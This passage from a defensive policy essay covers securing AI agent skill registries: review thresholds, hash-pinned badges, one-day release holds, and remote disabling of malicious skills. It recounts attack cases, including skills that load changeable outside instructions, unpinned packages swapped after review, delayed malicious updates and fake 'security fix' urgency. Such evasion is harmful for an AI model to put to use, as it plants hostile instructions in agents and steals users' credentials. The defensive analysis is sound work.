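The amount of review work depends heavily on the threshold. ClawHub has about 67,000 skills, and the most downloaded tenth receive nearly half of all downloads. Reviewing each of those for half an hour would take roughly 3,400 hours, or nearly two years of one person's work. That is a lot, but possible for a company whose agent has millions of users. Later versions would also need review, although a reviewer could often look only at what had changed.

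Attackers could keep each skill just below the threshold. If the registry counts related skills together, doing so would limit the attackers' reach, which is part of the threshold's purpose.

### Badges for one exact version

Clean Master, one of the ShadyPanda extensions, was harmless when it earned its Featured status, but a later update turned it into malware. A skill's badge should therefore apply only to the exact files the registry examined.

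Software can do this with a hash, a short code calculated from the files' contents. Changing even one character changes the hash, so the edited version would lose the badge. Li and colleagues propose treating users' permission the same way, so that an edited skill loses the approval given to its earlier version.

Anthropic ties each validation result to one commit, a saved state of a project's files. A proposed addition to the README of its community plugin repository describes an installation process that always fetches the scanned commit, even if the author has since changed the project. This would keep users from installing changes made to a linked skill after review.

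Authors who release often might seldom have a badge, but a registry could reduce this problem by continuing to offer the last reviewed version with its badge. Users might also have to approve so many updates that they stop reading the requests. Li and colleagues suggest asking for approval again only when the changes are large enough, but even a small change can be dangerous, since replacing one web address can redirect the whole installation. Users should have to approve any new address, script or request for access, but not a spelling correction.

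A hash also can't detect changes outside the skill. AIR's test skill kept the same files while AIR changed the web page it pointed to. AIR later scanned 142,836 skills and found that 17,822 of them, about one in eight, took instructions from at least one outside source that could change. According to Li and colleagues, those skills had 6.7 million installs.

Code that a skill downloads from elsewhere creates the same problem. In January 2026, researchers at SafeDep showed that a script in a skill could name a package without specifying a version. An attacker could publish a malicious version of the package after the review, and the script would install that version the next time it ran.

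Registries should therefore give a badge only to skills that contain their own instructions and fix the version of every package they use. Some legitimate skills need current documentation for a product that changes every week. These could stay in the registry without a badge, and their listings could name the outside site that provides the documentation.

### Holding new releases for a day

In the axios attack, scanners flagged the malicious dependency 16 minutes before the first bad version of axios came out, but npm let people install both. A registry can prevent this by holding every release until its scanners have finished.

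npm now does so. The wait is usually short but can reach 15 minutes or more at busy times, and GitHub doesn't guarantee a limit. Open VSX can also quarantine suspicious uploads before publication, as Loungou announced. ClawHub's tool for publishing plugins can wait for the security checks, by default for up to 30 minutes.

These waits end when the scanners finish. A fixed one-day hold would also give researchers time to look, and it would protect everyone equally. When users set their own cooldowns, those who install immediately may serve as testers for those who wait.

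Holding a release helps only if someone examines it during the hold. Outside researchers identified the Paperclip attacker's PyPI packages within two hours, but nobody seems to have reported the skills for three weeks. A skill registry should therefore give researchers access to releases during the hold and make problems easy to report.

A hold is useful against attacks that a scanner or researcher can recognise from the files. The Paperclip attacker waited nine days before adding the malicious instructions, which would have gained nothing if the changed version had started a new hold. Malware that stays inactive for several days could still get through, and AIR's method would work after a hold of any length.

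Security fixes would also wait, and users would keep a version with a known flaw. The balance depends on how quickly attackers exploit the flaw. In an invented example, a registry delivers a million updates, each to one user:

- One update in 10,000 is malicious, and a one-day hold stops half of those. It protects 50 users.
- One update in 100 fixes a serious flaw. If attackers exploit the flaw against one in 1,000 of the users who have to wait, the hold harms 10.
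- If they exploit it against one in 100, the hold harms 100.

A one-day hold is worthwhile at the lower exploitation rate but harmful at the higher one. Releasing urgent fixes sooner would reduce the harm while keeping the hold for everything else. GitHub's Dependabot already makes a similar exception for security fixes.

Attackers would also try to get faster review by presenting their updates as security fixes. The email that tricked chalk's maintainer relied on a false deadline, and a reviewer under pressure could make the same mistake. A fix should therefore go to the front of the queue but still be reviewed. The publisher should have to link to a public description of the flaw. If the update adds a new script, outside address or kind of access, it should go through the ordinary process. A fix given priority should reach existing users first and earn no ranking credit.

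### Keeping false alarms away from reviewers

ClawScan, ClawHub's review system, rated 25,504 skills suspicious in May. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take more than 4,200 hours, and most are probably harmless. Reviewers who spend their days clearing harmless skills may become less careful.

More selective scanners would leave reviewers with fewer skills to check. The system built by Wang and colleagues flagged only 620 skills across seven registries, and about two-thirds of those proved malicious. Reviewing all 620 at ten minutes each would take about 100 hours. A scanner that raises fewer false alarms may also miss more malware, so a registry should still send popular skills to a reviewer when a less selective scanner flags them.

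Publishers can also explain suspicious features in advance. Some security tools look like malware to a scanner, so npm now asks their makers to declare them and include a file describing their legitimate use. The declaration doesn't guarantee approval, and later versions must keep it. The makers must also publish through a method that enforces two-factor authentication, so a stolen password alone wouldn't be enough to release a new version.

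Skill registries could easily adopt this rule. An attacker could lie in the disclosure, but it would still draw a reviewer's attention to the features it covers.

Registries also need a way to correct their mistakes. Anthropic lets a publisher appeal each decision once. ClawHub has an appeal form for banned accounts and, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, can automatically ban some publishers who don't resolve a problem after a warning. A wrong ban does more damage than a wrong label on one skill, so a person should confirm a ban before it takes effect.

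### After removal

People who had installed the Paperclip copies kept the malicious files after Vercel and Microsoft removed the originals. Li and colleagues point out that the skill format has no way to send a removal notice to those copies.

Registries and agent makers could block malicious skills that users have already installed. A registry would publish a signed list of the hashes of malicious versions. The agent would download the list at startup and once a day, compare it with the installed skills, and refuse to load any that matched. Because the comparison happens on the user's computer, the registry wouldn't learn which skills the user has. The check would also catch exact copies installed from other places, such as many of the 413 repositories with TrojanPony skills. An attacker could evade it by changing one character, so registries would still have to search for near-copies.

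Chrome already disables malicious extensions on every device. Anthropic warns that when a publisher takes down a plugin, people's installed copies "may be removed", but it gives no details. The MCP Registry marks a removed server as "deleted" and normally keeps its description available, so other catalogues can see the change and remove their own listings.

Disabling software remotely can also do harm. A false alarm could stop a skill that a business uses every day, and governments or competitors might press a registry to use the list against skills they dislike. Registries should limit the list to malware, publish every entry with a reason, and reverse mistakes quickly. Users should be able to override a block after a clear warning. Chrome doesn't allow this for malware, but users can read a skill's instructions more easily than an extension's code.

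Disabling a skill doesn't recover stolen passwords, so registries also need to tell users what it could have taken. ClawHub could use its install reports to find and warn many of the affected people, if it stores them by account. Vercel counts installs anonymously, which is more private but leaves it unable to identify those people. It could instead show the warning the next time someone uses its command-line tool.

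Registries should also respond faster to outside reports. Omnicogg stayed on ClawHub for ten weeks after Cohen described it publicly. ClawHub once hid any skill that more than three users had reported, but reports alone no longer hide plugins and other packages, which protects honest publishers from false reports. A registry could keep that protection and still hide a skill from search and charts within hours when a researcher with a good record provides evidence.

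Finally, each registry should publish a short record of every malicious skill it removes, with the times of the malicious release, the first report and the removal, and the number of different people who installed the malicious version. PyPI's report on LiteLLM included most of this, but gave the number of downloads instead of the number of people. The registry should also break installs down by source, such as search, charts, direct links and agents' choices.

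Such records could embarrass a registry that reports more malware than its competitors because it looks harder. They could also show attackers which methods go undetected longest. Publishing the details a month later and leaving out how the scanners work would reduce that risk. Readers should judge a registry by how many people installed malware before the registry acted, since a high number of removals may only mean that it is looking for malware.
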